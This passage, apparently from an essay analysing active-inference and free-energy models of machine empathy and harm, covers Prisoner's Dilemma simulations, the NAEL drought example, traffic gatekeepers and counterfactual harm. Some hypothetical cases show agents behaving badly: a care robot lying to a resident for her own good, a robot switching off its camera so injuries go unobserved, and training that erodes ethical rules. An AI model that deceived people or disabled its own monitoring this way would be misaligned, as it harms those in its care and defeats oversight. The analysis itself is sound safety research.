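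In the main experiment, pairs of agents played 100 rounds, and each agent scored its options only one round ahead. Albarracin and colleagues averaged the results over 20 runs with different random seeds. When both agents had the same λ, the share of rounds in which both cooperated was:

| λ of both agents | Learning about the partner | Not learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 19.5% | 1.5% |
| 0.40 | 53.0% | 28.5% |
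| 0.50 | 82.9% | 82.9% |
| 0.70 | 99.1% | 99.7% |

The derivation accounts for most of the first column. With the policy precision of 4 that the paper uses in its own analysis, and if each agent correctly estimates how often the other cooperates, each should cooperate 74% of the time at λ = 0.40 and 91% at λ = 0.50. Both should then cooperate in 55% and 83% of rounds, close to the observed rates.

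The results show that there is a threshold more clearly than they show where it is. Two sets of runs without learning paired an agent with λ = 0.2 and a partner with λ = 0.7. Both agents cooperated in 49% of rounds in one set and 1.8% in the other. According to the paper, the threshold depends on whether one agent's λ varies or both do, but that can't explain different results for the same pair of weights.

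Pairs with high λ also recovered quickly when one of them defected. Albarracin and colleagues compare this to apology and forgiveness, but the comparison seems generous, because an agent can only forgive a defection if it could have held it against its partner. At λ = 0.7, the advantage of cooperating is at least 1.5 whatever the agent expects from its partner, so the occasional defections, which are random slips, never give the other agent a reason to stop cooperating.

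The same indifference to how its partner behaves makes a caring agent easy to exploit. With λ = 0.6 against a partner with λ = 0, it cooperated while the partner defected, and fell 5 points behind in almost every round. In a separate test against a partner that always defected, the agent predicted the defections almost perfectly and cooperated anyway. Cooperating still scored higher than defecting, because the agent counted its own loss of 1 point as 0.4 and its partner's gain of 4 points as 2.4.

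Whether that is a fault depends on who the partner is. A parent who feeds a baby gives a lot and gets little back, and nobody thinks the baby is exploiting the parent. The pair also earned a total of 5 points a round, rather than the 2 they would have earned by both defecting. Exploitation is a problem when the partner could have cooperated and chose not to, but G_social has no term for what anyone deserves.

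Albarracin and colleagues also tried weights below zero. Two agents that each gave the other's points a weight of −0.4, and so wanted the other to score low, defected in every round, compared with 99.9% of rounds for two purely selfish agents. Defecting is already the best way for an agent to earn points, so one that also wants to hurt its partner has no more harmful move available. Any test for malice would need a game in which an agent must give up some of its own points to hurt another.

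### Better prediction and longer plans

Albarracin and colleagues compared three types of agent to separate the effect of predicting a partner from the effect of caring about it. The first had λ = 0 and didn't learn about its partner, the second had λ = 0 but did learn, and the third learned and had λ = 0.6. Each type played against its own kind in 25 runs. Both agents cooperated in 95% of rounds when λ was 0.6, and in almost none when λ was 0, whether or not they learned.

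This follows from the derivation, because at λ = 0 the advantage of cooperating is −(p + 1). That is negative for every possible p, so no estimate of p could have made cooperation worthwhile. The simulation confirms that the program matches the equation, but it doesn't show that understanding other people never makes an agent cooperate.

Learning helped agents that already gave some weight to their partner's outcomes. Against a partner with λ = 0.7, it raised mutual cooperation from 46.9% to 52.8% when the agent's own λ was 0.4, but only from 1.8% to 2.2% when it was 0.2. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* reports a similar split in reinforcement-learning agents. They helped each other only when a partner's distress affected their own wellbeing, not when they merely observed it.

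The selfish agent beat the caring agent by 4.99 points a round whether or not it could learn, so in this game it didn't need to understand its partner to exploit it. Albarracin and colleagues warn that a selfish agent could use a good model of its partner to manipulate them, and say their results demonstrate this risk directly, but this result doesn't. A selfish agent would need to understand its partner if it had to win their trust first, as a swindler does.

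Prediction becomes more useful when an agent plans further ahead. Albarracin and colleagues paired an agent with λ = 0.3 with a partner that played tit-for-tat, copying the agent's last move. When the agent evaluated only the next round, it cooperated 47% of the time. When it planned two rounds ahead, it cooperated 95% of the time, and its average payoff rose from 2.37 to 2.93.

Planning can make a selfish agent cooperate. Suppose an agent with λ = 0 knows that its partner is playing tit-for-tat and is about to cooperate. If it plans two rounds ahead, its best plan is to cooperate now for 3 points and defect next round for 5, a total of 8. The best plan that starts with defection earns 5 and then 1, a total of 6. If the agent replans after every round, it will keep postponing the defection and so continue to cooperate. The finding that prediction without caring produces no cooperation therefore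 holds for agents that look one round ahead, but not for selfish agents in general.

However, this kind of cooperation protects only people who can retaliate. Tit-for-tat works because a partner who is wronged will defect next time. A selfish robot has no reason to treat a care-home resident well if she can't complain or won't remember what happened, however far ahead it plans.

Longer plans slightly reduced cooperation when the partner didn't respond much to what the agent did. In pairs with λ = 0.4, mutual cooperation fell from 52.9% to 46.1% when one agent planned three rounds ahead instead of one. At λ = 0.5 and above, the longer plan made almost no difference. Albarracin and colleagues conclude that planning amplifies whatever the agent believes about how its partner will react, and does not itself favour cooperation or defection.

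### What the agents are given

The designers set each agent's λ and kept it fixed throughout these runs. The paper acknowledges this and adds that the model can show what concern for others does but not where it comes from. Other limitations include a small game with only four outcomes and a planner that must consider twice as many policies for each extra round. When the agent plans several rounds ahead, it also predicts its partner's later moves from the simple starting assumption, not from what it has learned.

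The payoff table is a bigger limitation for studying harm. Albarracin and colleagues describe the agent's preferences, C, as coming from the table, but the formula that scores its actions uses the points directly. G_self is the agent's expected points with a minus sign, and G_other is the same for the partner. The score therefore involves no preference distribution P̃(o) and no risk. It involves no ambiguity either, because each agent sees exactly what both players did. Apart from the bonus for learning about the partner, these are expected-utility agents that assign some utility to their partner's points.

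Albarracin and colleagues accept that any system with separate parts for predicting a partner and valuing its outcomes should behave similarly. They think active inference adds a "common currency" because it expresses the agent's own preferences, the partner's welfare and the value of information as expected free energy. But using the same formula for two people doesn't make their scores comparable. If a designer doubles the partner's log preferences, an agent with λ = 0.3 will rank its actions as if λ were 0.46. Someone with sharp preferences about everything would count for more than someone who rarely minds what happens, even if both were equally hurt when things went badly.

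The table also supplies everything the agents know about harm. Each agent knows what every outcome is worth to its partner without having to ask or look, so λ determines how the agent uses a harm signal but doesn't help it get one. Suppose the care robot can lift a resident now or ask her first. Asking delays the robot's round, a loss of 1 for the robot, and makes the resident wait, a loss of 0.5 for her. Lifting involves no loss for the robot but a loss of 4 for the resident, because her shoulder is sore. If the robot knows about her shoulder, it will ask whenever λ is above about 0.22. If it doesn't know and assumes that lifting involves no loss for her, it will lift her at every λ, including 1.

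### Caring only about people who care back

Albarracin and colleagues suggest letting λ change during an interaction, so that an agent gives less weight to the outcomes of a partner that exploits it and more to those of a partner that cooperates. They did not implement this in the model, though they say related work is under way. Letting λ change would probably stop an agent from cooperating forever with a partner that always defects.

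It would be a poor rule for a care robot, though. A resident with dementia may hit out at anyone who tries to wash her. A robot that infers other people's λ from their behaviour could conclude that she doesn't care what happens to it, lower its own λ, and handle her more roughly, which would make her hit out more.

λ multiplies everything in the partner's score, so an agent with a single λ can't care less about its partner's finances without also caring less about his injuries. People can stop lending money to a friend who never pays it back and still be unwilling to hurt him. A designer could use a fixed weight for serious harms and another for ordinary gains that depends on how the partner behaves. But the agent would then need to know which outcomes are serious harms, and a table of points doesn't include that information.

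### Robots that make way

An earlier model, described by Matsumura, Esaki and colleagues (2024) in *Active Inference With Empathy Mechanism for Socially Behaved Artificial Agents*, applied empathy to mobile robots moving around one another rather than to players in a game. As Albarracin and colleagues describe it, each robot simulates the other's perspective using a model with the same structure as its own. It estimates the other's internal state and can then choose movements that lower the other's expected free energy.

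When one of two robots was empathic, the other's journey was 13.7% shorter than under standard active inference, and the gap between them was 25.8% larger. The empathic robot's own journey was 8.2% longer.

The robot tried to lower the expected free energy it estimated for the other agent, while the researchers measured distance and the gap between the two. Distance is a reasonable stand-in for welfare when a robot only has to reach a destination, but it works less well for people. Someone with a walking frame may prefer a longer route to a short one that passes close to a fast machine, and a gap wide enough to prevent a collision may still frighten her.

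Okada and Yanagisawa (2022), in *Modeling Human Prediction and Robot Compassion for Passing Behavior*, study the similar problem of a robot and a person passing each other. They point out that a good encounter depends partly on how dangerous and how natural the robot's movement is, and on how smoothly the person can keep moving. In earlier work, they asked people to rate how surprised they were by a robot's behaviour. These ratings reflect people's experience more directly than measurements of distance do, though surprise isn't the same as harm.

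Matsumura and colleagues' robot also behaved more socially among altruistic others and less socially among selfish ones. This gives it some of the flexibility that a fixed λ lacks, but also some of the problems of caring only about people who care back. For example, a nurse running to an emergency doesn't make way for anyone, so the robot could become less considerate towards her when it should be especially considerate.

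Members of the same group have since proposed a broader theory. In *e-person Architecture and Framework for Human-AI Co-adventure Relationship*, Esaki, Matsumura and colleagues (2025) treat reducing uncertainty together with others as the basis of ethics. This could prevent many misunderstandings, but as with *NAEL*, the harm could remain after the uncertainty is gone.

### Mistaking others for oneself

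A small child who takes a goldfish out of its bowl and tucks it into bed cares about the fish but wrongly assumes it wants what the child would want. An agent that models others on itself can make the same mistake, and a higher λ doesn't correct it.

Suppose a care robot works best in a cool room and prefers cool to warm by 0.8 to 0.2. The resident prefers warm to cool by 0.9 to 0.1. If the robot knows her preferences and can control the heating, it will keep the room warm whenever λ is above about 0.39. But if it assumes that she has the same preferences as it does, G_other equals G_self for every setting of the heating, and the formula becomes:

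G_social = (1 − λ)G_self + λG_self = G_self

λ has disappeared. The most caring robot possible will then turn the heating down, exactly as a selfish one would.

Albarracin and colleagues' agents avoid the simplest form of this mistake because they look up the partner's own payoff. They also learn some ways the partner differs from them, such as how much it reciprocates. But they assume the partner has the same possible states as they do and observes them in the same way. That assumption is safe when two copies of one program play the same game. The researchers say the ultimate goal is to let agents with very different models understand each other, but they leave this to future work.

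A robot and a person differ in more than their preferences. A robot that has never been tired may have no state in its model for tiredness. Without one, it can't represent a resident as tired, whatever preferences it attributes to her. It might see her slowing down on the way to the dining room, infer that she is in no hurry, and take her the long way round.

*Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* argues that an agent has to learn the structure of another agent's world model when that model differs from its own. The paper suggests starting from what psychologists know about how people represent each other's minds, and predicts that empathic agents will be naturally curious about others. This would be an improvement if it worked. For example, a robot that could add a state for tiredness to its model might learn to offer the resident a rest.

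Even then, the robot might not be honest with her. The paper notes that a benevolent agent could deceive people if manipulating them improved their wellbeing. If the resident refuses to rest because she wants to see her friends at lunch, a robot with λ = 1 that gives her tiredness more weight than her wish for company might falsely tell her that lunch is cancelled.

Some researchers expect agents to acquire concern for others without a designer adding it. Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that empathy arises naturally from learned reward models, because a mind that learns to value its own states extends that value to similar states in others. *Against empathy-by-default* replies that the two situations aren't very similar, and that brains easily attach different feelings to similar things, such as tofu and feta. Even if Millidge is right, a robot whose concern spread by resemblance would probably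 come to care about other robots before people, and people before goldfish.

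## Scoring an action by the free energy of everyone affected

The empathy weight λ brings one partner into an agent's score, but many actions affect more than one other party. *NAEL* describes an agent that adds up the expected free energy of everyone involved, whether human, animal or machine. Its designers, Bianca Maria Lerma and Rafael Peñaloza, want moral behaviour to emerge from this total without giving the agent human moral intuitions.

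### How NAEL chooses

The agent has three layers. In the perception layer, neural networks build a model of the surroundings from sensor data and predict what will happen next. A reasoning layer then removes any action that breaks an ethical rule or is likely enough to break one. A selection layer picks the best of the remaining actions.

The reasoning layer combines three kinds of logic. Deontic logic represents what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. Standpoint logic represents how things look to each of the other agents. Subjective logic splits the agent's opinion of a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. Lerma and Peñaloza connect the three only loosely, because a tighter combination might be undecidable, meaning no procedure could settle every question in it.

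The selection layer minimises the global expected free energy:

G_global = Σᵢ E_Qᵢ[Fᵢ] + F_env

Fᵢ is the free energy of agent i, and Qᵢ is what agent i believes. The deciding agent has to estimate both. F_env accounts for "ecological uncertainty", but the paper gives no formula for it.

Lerma and Peñaloza define free energy in terms of an agent's beliefs and generative model, without a preference distribution. Only their worked example gives the agent one, called C, which can express how much a community's survival matters. So it is unclear whether the summed free energy of everyone affected measures how unpredictable their lives are or how far their lives fall short of what they want.

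### Sharing water in a drought

In the example, an agent distributes a limited amount of water each day in a valley with two communities and a wildlife sanctuary. One plan gives 70% to the first community, 30% to the second and nothing to the sanctuary. The other gives each community 40% and the sanctuary 20%. Lerma and Peñaloza suggest that this plan may be better in the long run because it preserves biodiversity and reduces the risk of ecological collapse.

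They compute no scores for the two plans. They say only that the agent will choose 40/40/20 if that plan's total is lower, which would be true of any two plans.

Some invented numbers show how much the missing details matter. Suppose both communities have a preference of 0.95 for having enough water and 0.05 for not having enough, and the agent will observe directly whether they have enough. Their part of the score is then just risk. For the sanctuary, the table compares two versions of F_env. One is the agent's uncertainty about whether the sanctuary will survive, and the other is risk, with a preference of 0.9 for survival.

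| | 70/30/0: forecast | Score | 40/40/20: forecast | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First community has enough water | 0.95 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.324 |
| Second community has enough water | 0.60 | 0.556 | 0.75 | 0.225 |
| Sanctuary survives, scored by uncertainty | 0.10 | 0.325 | 0.70 | 0.611 |
| **Total with uncertainty** | | **0.881** | | **1.160** |
| Sanctuary survives, scored by preference | 0.10 | 1.758 | 0.70 | 0.154 |
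| **Total with preference** | | **2.314** | | **0.703** |

A lower score is better, so the agent saves the sanctuary only if someone has told it to prefer that the sanctuary survives. If F_env measures uncertainty, the agent lets the sanctuary die, partly because its death is easier to predict.

The paper's own measure of ecological stability has a similar problem. It is the entropy of the mix of species, which is high when a sanctuary has many species in similar numbers and zero when only one species survives. An agent that treated this entropy as uncertainty to minimise would therefore work towards leaving only one species. The designer would have to reverse the sign, and would do so because biodiversity is good.

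### When a rule and the total disagree

Lerma and Peñaloza write that the agent may choose 40/40/20 "even if it conflicts with short-term prescriptive obligations". But that choice seems unavailable if the reasoning layer has already removed every plan that breaks a rule.

The one stated rule requires the agent to give water to any community that went without the day before. Both plans give both communities some water every day, so this rule doesn't produce a conflict. But if another rule guaranteed the first community 60% of the water, a strict filter would remove the 40/40/20 plan before the agent scored it, and the agent would have to choose 70/30/0 however bad that plan's total was.

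The filter may remove only forbidden actions, while obligations merely count in a plan's favour. But in standard deontic logic, an obligation to do something is the same as a prohibition on not doing it, so if the agent must give the first community 60%, giving it 40% is forbidden. Alternatively, the rules may have weights that a large enough improvement in the total can outweigh. The paper mentions "obligation weights", but such rules wouldn't reliably protect a small group from a plan that benefits everyone else.

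Even a strict rule might not last. The agent adjusts its obligation weights by gradient descent, a method that repeatedly changes a model's parameters in whatever direction lowers a chosen quantity, in this case the global free energy. If a rule keeps the agent from a plan with lower global free energy, training would tend to weaken that rule.

Lerma and Peñaloza acknowledge that formal guarantees of ethical safety remain an open challenge, and that the sum may be intractable to compute at scale. They still think NAEL is best suited to highly uncertain and ethically ambiguous settings, where the lack of a guarantee would also worry people most.

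### Predictable misery

*NAEL* defines ethical behaviour as minimising "unpredictability and harm" across all agents. The formula has no separate term for harm, so low free energy has to represent both low unpredictability and low harm.

There is a case for treating lower free energy and greater wellbeing as the same thing. An animal that is starving, freezing or bleeding is in a state that is improbable for its kind, and returning to its usual states lowers its surprise. *How mood tunes prediction* suggests that people's overall sense of how well things are going depends on how they expect their free energy to change. If that is right, an agent that lowered other people's free energy would usually be helping them.

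But a man held in forced labour on a fishing boat may know that his captain beats him on 95% of days. His average surprise about whether he'll be beaten is then only 0.20 a day. If a patrol frees him, he won't know where he will sleep or whether he'll find work. If ten different things are equally likely to happen to him, his surprise is ln 10, or 2.30. Judged by surprise alone, the rescue makes his life more than ten times worse. The sum also includes the surprise of the captain and crew, who weren't expecting the patrol.

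Even if freedom is surprising only at first, the rescue would not start to lower his free energy until his new life became more predictable than life on the boat, and few free lives are that monotonous. Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, also ask whether people are supposed to minimise their free energy over a day, a lifetime or "the arc of our species". They point to a terminally ill patient who finally takes an exciting trip, with hardly any time left to benefit from better predictions.

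Tracking changes in free energy doesn't help. Joffily and Coricelli define valence by how fast free energy falls, so they count constant free energy as neutral whether surprise is high or low. After a few years on the boat, the man's free energy would hardly change from week to week, so his condition would count as neutral.

### "But people prefer not to suffer"

The usual reply, which Friston gave to the dark-room problem, is that surprise depends on the agent's model. On this view, the man on the boat has a deep expectation of not being beaten, and every beating violates it.

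That fixes the example. If he prefers a day without a beating by 0.99 to 0.01, a day on the boat has a risk of 4.18 and a day without any chance of a beating has a risk of 0.01. The agent would now choose to free him. However, this answer comes from the 0.99, which already specifies what is bad for him. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* makes the technical version of this point, that the location of the free-energy minimum depends on whether the model includes preferences. An agent can't learn from the sum that beatings are bad for people if somebody has to tell it that before it can compute the sum.

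Sun and Firestone press a similar objection against predictive processing as a theory of mind. They argue that calling some predictions "optimistic" reintroduces desires without acknowledging it, because a prediction is only optimistic if it is about something the person wants. Biology can't account for all of these predictions. They imagine a "Homeostatic Room", which is dark and empty but has a thermostat and a drip that delivers exactly the right nutrients. Someone whose only expectations were about their body should be perfectly content there, yet most people would want to leave. An agent that knew only people's bodily preferences might build such rooms for everybody and score very well on total free energy.

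People also want different things. An ascetic hopes for a day of solitary meditation, while someone else hopes for a feast with friends. So the agent would need to know each person's preferences, including unusual ones.

In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark reply that predictive processing can explain where goals come from. Some are innate, and people learn others through habit or from parents and peers. Goals also change in response to evidence about whether they are attainable. If a child sees herself as a maths whiz but then finds that she isn't very good at maths, she revises that expectation, and what was a goal becomes more like a belief.

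This may well be how people work, but it makes the sum a worse guide to harm. Suppose the man on the boat gives up hope, and his expectation of a day without a beating falls from 0.99 to 0.5. Staying on the boat now has a risk of 0.49, while a life without beatings has a risk of 0.69, because risk is lowest when outcomes match the preferred frequencies. The agent would therefore leave him on the boat, where his suffering has gone on for so long that it hardly adds to the score.

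*How Stress Can Change Our Deepest Preferences* uses the free energy principle to explain how people get used to stress. An agent trying to lower a prisoner's free energy could deliberately help him get used to prison by teaching him to expect less, which is often easier than getting him out.

Lerma and Peñaloza's agent also shifts its own preferences as the drought continues. This could be sensible if, for example, it started to prioritize drinking water over irrigation. But if it shifted them in whatever direction lowered the total free energy, its preferences would come to match drought conditions.

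### Adding up different people's free energy

Even an agent that knows what everyone prefers must add their free energies together, although each comes from a different model, as *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a review of the textbook of that name, points out. As with the empathy weight, those with sharper preferences count for more in the sum.

A rich man might prefer good wine to ordinary wine by 0.999 to 0.001, while a labourer who is used to hunger prefers eating to going hungry by only 0.9 to 0.1. If the rich man is certain to get ordinary wine, he adds 6.9 to the total free energy. If the labourer is certain to go hungry, she adds 2.3. The agent would therefore buy the good wine instead of food. A designer could rescale everyone's preferences so that hunger always outweighed wine, but would already need to know which harm was more serious.

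The total also depends on who counts as one agent. In the water example, each community seems to get a single term, and the paper doesn't give their populations. If 7,000 people live in the first community and 3,000 in the second, the 70/30/0 plan gives every resident the same amount. The 40/40/20 plan looks fairer, but it gives each person in the second community 2.3 times as much water as each person in the first. Giving every resident their own term would fix this, but then the sanctuary's animals would need terms too, and someone would have to decide whether to count an ant the same as an antelope.

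### Counting the worst-measured people least

*NAEL* also lets data quality affect how much a community counts. If the data from the second community are very uncertain, "its ethical priority may be attenuated in proportion to its u score", where u is the measure of uncertainty in subjective logic.

The motive is presumably to stop the agent from acting on bad information, since a faulty sensor might report a shortage that doesn't exist, or a community might exaggerate its needs to get more water. Those are good reasons to doubt a report, but they don't make the people it describes less important.

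The water example illustrates this effect. Excluding the sanctuary, the two plans scored almost the same, with 0.556 for 70/30/0 and 0.549 for 40/40/20. Suppose u is 0.1 for the first community and 0.6 for the second, and the agent multiplies each community's score by 1 − u. The totals become 0.22 for 70/30/0 and 0.38 for 40/40/20, so the agent now clearly prefers the first plan, which leaves the second community short.

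Poor communities often have the worst data, and a drought can make the data worse by closing the clinic that sent the reports. If the reports stopped and u reached 1, the community would have no weight. Missing information about people's condition shouldn't lower their priority, just as a paramedic who can't find a patient's pulse doesn't leave that patient until last.

The agent could instead include its uncertainty in its forecast. If it doesn't know whether the second community's well is dry, it can assign that a probability and give the possible deaths their full weight. It could also check the well. Lerma and Peñaloza suggest that it might move its sensing drones to gather more information as the drought continues, which would help if it sent them to the second community. It would be safer to leave that community's priority unchanged until the drones returned.

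### Gatekeepers in traffic

Despite these problems, there is a good reason to want agents to consider a shared total. *A Collective Variational Principle Unifying Bayesian Inference, Game Theory, and Thermodynamics* (Bouchaffra, Ykhlef and colleagues, 2026) proves that when each member of a group minimises free energy locally, under certain limits on rationality and information, the stationary points of the group's collective free energy correspond to approximate Nash equilibria, where nobody can do much better by changing only their own behaviour. Such an equilibrium can be a bad outcome, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both players defect.

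Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI*, cite *Free-Energy Equilibria* for the idea that minimising a sum of free energies can reach solutions that selfish agents would miss. They also test a version of this idea in a traffic simulation where some cars have a gatekeeper, a program that predicts danger and can make the car drive more carefully. The gatekeeper has the stakeholders' true preferences but keeps them hidden from the agent it supervises, which is meant to make the preferences harder to game.

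The risk measure is called Cumulative Risk Exposure. In its general form, it adds up expected loss over future time steps, plus or minus a term for uncertainty. Subtracting that term encourages exploration and adding it discourages unpredictable behaviour, which Walters and colleagues think may be better where safety is critical. In the experiment they dropped the term, because the gatekeepers could observe everything. With δ as the discount on later steps and L as the loss, this leaves:

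Risk = Σₜ δᵗ E[Lₜ]

They acknowledge that this is the same as time-discounted expected utility. The experiment therefore tests whether looking ahead and sharing risk estimates make traffic safer, and a system that doesn't use free energy could do both.

Of the 24 vehicles on the simulated road, twelve were background traffic that changed lanes aggressively. The other twelve could drive in a "Defensive" style or a "Hotshot" style, which involved tailgating and pushing into gaps. Walters and colleagues put gatekeepers in either four of those twelve (a sixth of all the traffic) or all twelve. They ran each set-up in 1,200 simulated worlds for up to 80 steps, and compared the results with runs in which all twelve used the Defensive style or all twelve used the Hotshot style.

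Every five steps, each gatekeeper simulated 128 possible futures, looking ten steps ahead. It then replaced its own car's risk with the average for the neighbourhood. If the average rose above 2.2, the car switched to defensive driving, and it switched back once the average fell below 1.8.

When all twelve cars had gatekeepers, crashes were about as rare as in the all-defensive runs for the first half of the simulation, but became more common after that. During the first half, the cars also drove almost as close to their target speed as the hotshots did. Around step 25, their average loss was well below that of either comparison group. For most of the run, only 10–40% of the cars were driving defensively at any one time. Four gatekeepers reduced crashes slightly but measurably compared with the all-hotshot runs.

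Walters and colleagues conclude that even a few gatekeepers can benefit everyone on the road. The crash results are weak evidence for this, because each run tracked collisions for four cars with gatekeepers, so the improvement may have mostly benefited those cars.

Adding up risk is less of a problem here than in the drought because every car has the same loss function. The researchers wrote this function to reward a car for staying near a target speed and keeping a safe distance, and to penalise it for crashing. They chose the size of the crash penalty and the danger threshold by rule of thumb, and assumed for the experiment that their definition of loss was accurate and sufficient. They suggest that anyone who wants fewer crashes can increase the penalty. The gatekeepers therefore predict when outcomes that people have already labelled unsafe are likely, and would treat any other outcome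 as harmless.

Averaging can also hide a danger that the gatekeepers have correctly predicted. Suppose five hotshots are driving near each other, and one has a risk of 4 while the other four each have a risk of 1. The average is 1.6, which is below the threshold, so none of them slows down, including the one in danger.

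## What the agent must be able to observe for harm to count

An agent can count only the harms in its model, however it adds up people's outcomes. The care robot asked before lifting because its model had a state for "hurt", the robot could observe that state, and the model assigned the state a 5% chance of resulting from a lift and a preference of only 0.001. If any one of these four conditions were missing, the robot would lift without asking.

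| What is missing | How the robot goes wrong | Lift | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state for the harm | It has only "helped" and "delayed", and counts an injured resident as helped | 0.104 | 0.155 |
| An observation that reveals it | Its camera is off, so every injured resident registers as "helped" | 0.105 | 0.155 |
| A correct prediction of what causes it | It thinks lifting hurts people only 0.1% of the time | 0.104 | 0.155 |
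| A preference against it | It likes "hurt" exactly as much as "helped", at 0.4505 each | 0.599 | 0.633 |

Lower scores are better. The first three faults give almost identical scores, so someone who saw only the robot's choices couldn't tell which fault it had. But the faults need different repairs. A better camera won't help a robot that has no state for injuries. Cutting the preference for "hurt" to one in a million would fix none of the three, because the robot would still expect to observe almost no injuries.

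Wrong predictions are especially likely when harm takes time to appear. If a resident's bruises show only the next morning, the robot may never connect them with the lift, even if it learns to recognise bruises perfectly.

### A sensor that misses injuries

Sensors fail partially more often than completely. Suppose the robot relies on residents to report injuries, but they report only 20% of them because some can't speak and others don't want to complain. The robot observes the other injuries as "helped". It knows this and still believes that lifting hurts people 5% of the time.

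It now expects to observe "hurt" in only 1% of lifts, so the risk of lifting falls from 0.247 to 0.117. Ambiguity adds 0.025, because the robot can't be sure what it will observe after an injury. Lifting therefore scores 0.142 and asking still scores 0.155, so the robot lifts. Its preferences and its beliefs about injuries haven't changed. The robot switches from asking to lifting when residents report fewer than about 27% of injuries.

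The information-seeking part of the score only partly offsets this. With a poor sensor, the robot learns less by lifting, so the information gain from lifting falls from 0.199 to 0.031, which counts against lifting. But the robot also expects to see fewer injuries, which raises its expected log preference from −0.445 to −0.173, a bigger change. With the camera off, the robot never observes an injury, so the information gain is zero and lifting scores 0.105.

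If the robot controlled the camera, it would lift with the camera off, because lifting with it on scores 0.247. Curiosity would make it leave the camera on only if it thought the risk of injury was below about 0.3%, and at that risk the camera would rarely show an injury.

### Preferring that people are unhurt

The designer could instead give the robot preferences over states, so that it prefers residents to be unhurt rather than to look unhurt. Champion and colleagues leave open whether agents behave differently under the two versions of the score, but in this example they do. Asking scores 0.155 in every case below.

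| Injuries the robot can observe | Lift, preferences over observations | Lift, preferences over states |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.247 | 0.247 |
| 20% | 0.142 | 0.272 |
| None | 0.105 | 0.247 |

With preferences over states, risk depends on the injuries the robot expects, so it stays at 0.247 however bad the sensor is. In the 20% case, ambiguity raises the total to 0.272. The robot asks every time. Lifting scores the same with the camera on or off, so the robot has no reason to switch it off or back on.

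A designer who has to use preferences over observations can sometimes adjust them to account for injuries the sensor misses. When residents report one injury in five, a preference for one "hurt" reading per thousand lifts amounts to a preference for five injuries per thousand. To get one injury per thousand, the designer would set the preference for "hurt" readings to 0.0002. Lifting then scores 0.158, and the robot narrowly chooses to ask. With the camera off, the robot never receives a "hurt" reading, so adjusting the preference has no effect.

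Da Costa and colleagues think active inference is a method for making safe decisions, partly because a user can write an agent's goals explicitly into its world model. The faulty sensor shows why explicit goals might help, but they help only while the model keeps predicting injuries that the robot rarely sees.

Suppose the designer based the 5% figure on records of 100 lifts, five of which hurt someone. The robot then watches carers lift residents and updates the figure by counting injuries. It wrongly assumes that it will learn of every injury, when it learns of only one in five. After about 190 more lifts, its estimate falls below 2.4%, and it starts lifting without asking. By then it has missed seven or eight injuries. With more experience, the estimate approaches 1% and the robot becomes more confident in it.

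A robot that knew its sensor missed 80% of injuries would avoid this. After each "helped" reading, it would still think there was a 4% chance that the lift had hurt someone, and its estimate would stay near 5% on average. But it can't learn that miss rate from the same readings, because they would look the same whether 5% of lifts caused injuries and residents reported a fifth of them, or 1% caused injuries and residents reported them all. To learn the rate, it needs a nurse to examine some of the residents who said nothing.

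### Harm as a comparison

So far we have treated "hurt" as a condition that a resident is either in or not. But whether someone has harmed her usually depends on what would have happened otherwise. If her shoulder aches after the robot lifts her, the robot harmed her only if her shoulder wouldn't have ached anyway. If a doctor treats a dying man and he dies, we want to know whether the disease or the treatment killed him.

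Philosophers call the most widely accepted version of this idea the counterfactual comparative account. It holds that an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn it into a quantity:

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

Here a is the action the agent took, x is the situation, y is what happened, and U is the utility of the person affected. ā is a default action, such as giving no treatment. The sum runs over each outcome y* that the default might have brought. Each term is how much better off the person would have been under y*, multiplied by how likely y* was, given what actually happened. Outcomes that would have left the person worse off count as zero, so they can't cancel the harm.

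Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover on their own. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments therefore have an 80% recovery rate. But everyone who dies after treatment 1 would have died anyway, while half of the people treatment 2 kills would have lived without it. If recovery is worth 1 and death 0, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2.

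Richens and colleagues prove that the difference in expected utility between an action and the default equals the action's expected benefit minus its expected harm. Treatment 1 has a benefit of 0.3 and no harm, and treatment 2 has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1, so an agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent between them. If the harm is multiplied by a positive weight and subtracted from the utility, as they propose, the agent prefers treatment 1.

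This differs from avoiding risk, as another of their examples shows. Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return her $80. A risk-averse assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade, however averse it is. It either enlarges the investment or cancels it, because it treats market swings as if it had caused them. An assistant that penalises harm makes the trade if the weight on harm is about 12 or more, and otherwise multiplies the investment by 20.

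They also applied the measure to a statistical model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to data from randomised trials. Compared with the dose that reduced symptoms most on average, a lower dose cut expected harm by 90% and the improvement in symptoms by only 2%.

### Is expected free energy blind to this?

Richens and colleagues use "factual objective" for any objective that averages a fixed score J(a, x, y), which depends on the action, the situation and the outcome. Expected utility and the usual rewards in reinforcement learning are examples. They prove that for every factual objective, the environment can change in a way that allows the policy that maximizes the objective to be needlessly harmful, even if the agent retrains. "Needlessly" means that another action would have caused less harm with at least as high an expected utility. They assume that the agent has at least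 two alternatives to the default action, and that the best outcome of each action is better for the person than the worst outcome of any other.

The proof uses environments that have the same outcome statistics but differ in which actions cause harm. Suppose two hospitals offer treatments A and B, and in both, 80% of patients recover with either treatment and 50% with neither. In the first hospital, only A kills people who would have lived without it, and in the second, only B does. A factual objective gives each treatment the same score in both hospitals, so an agent following it will do needless harm in one of them, whichever treatment it favours. A designer could add a penalty for deaths under treatment A, but in the second hospital that would push the agent towards B, the harmful treatment.

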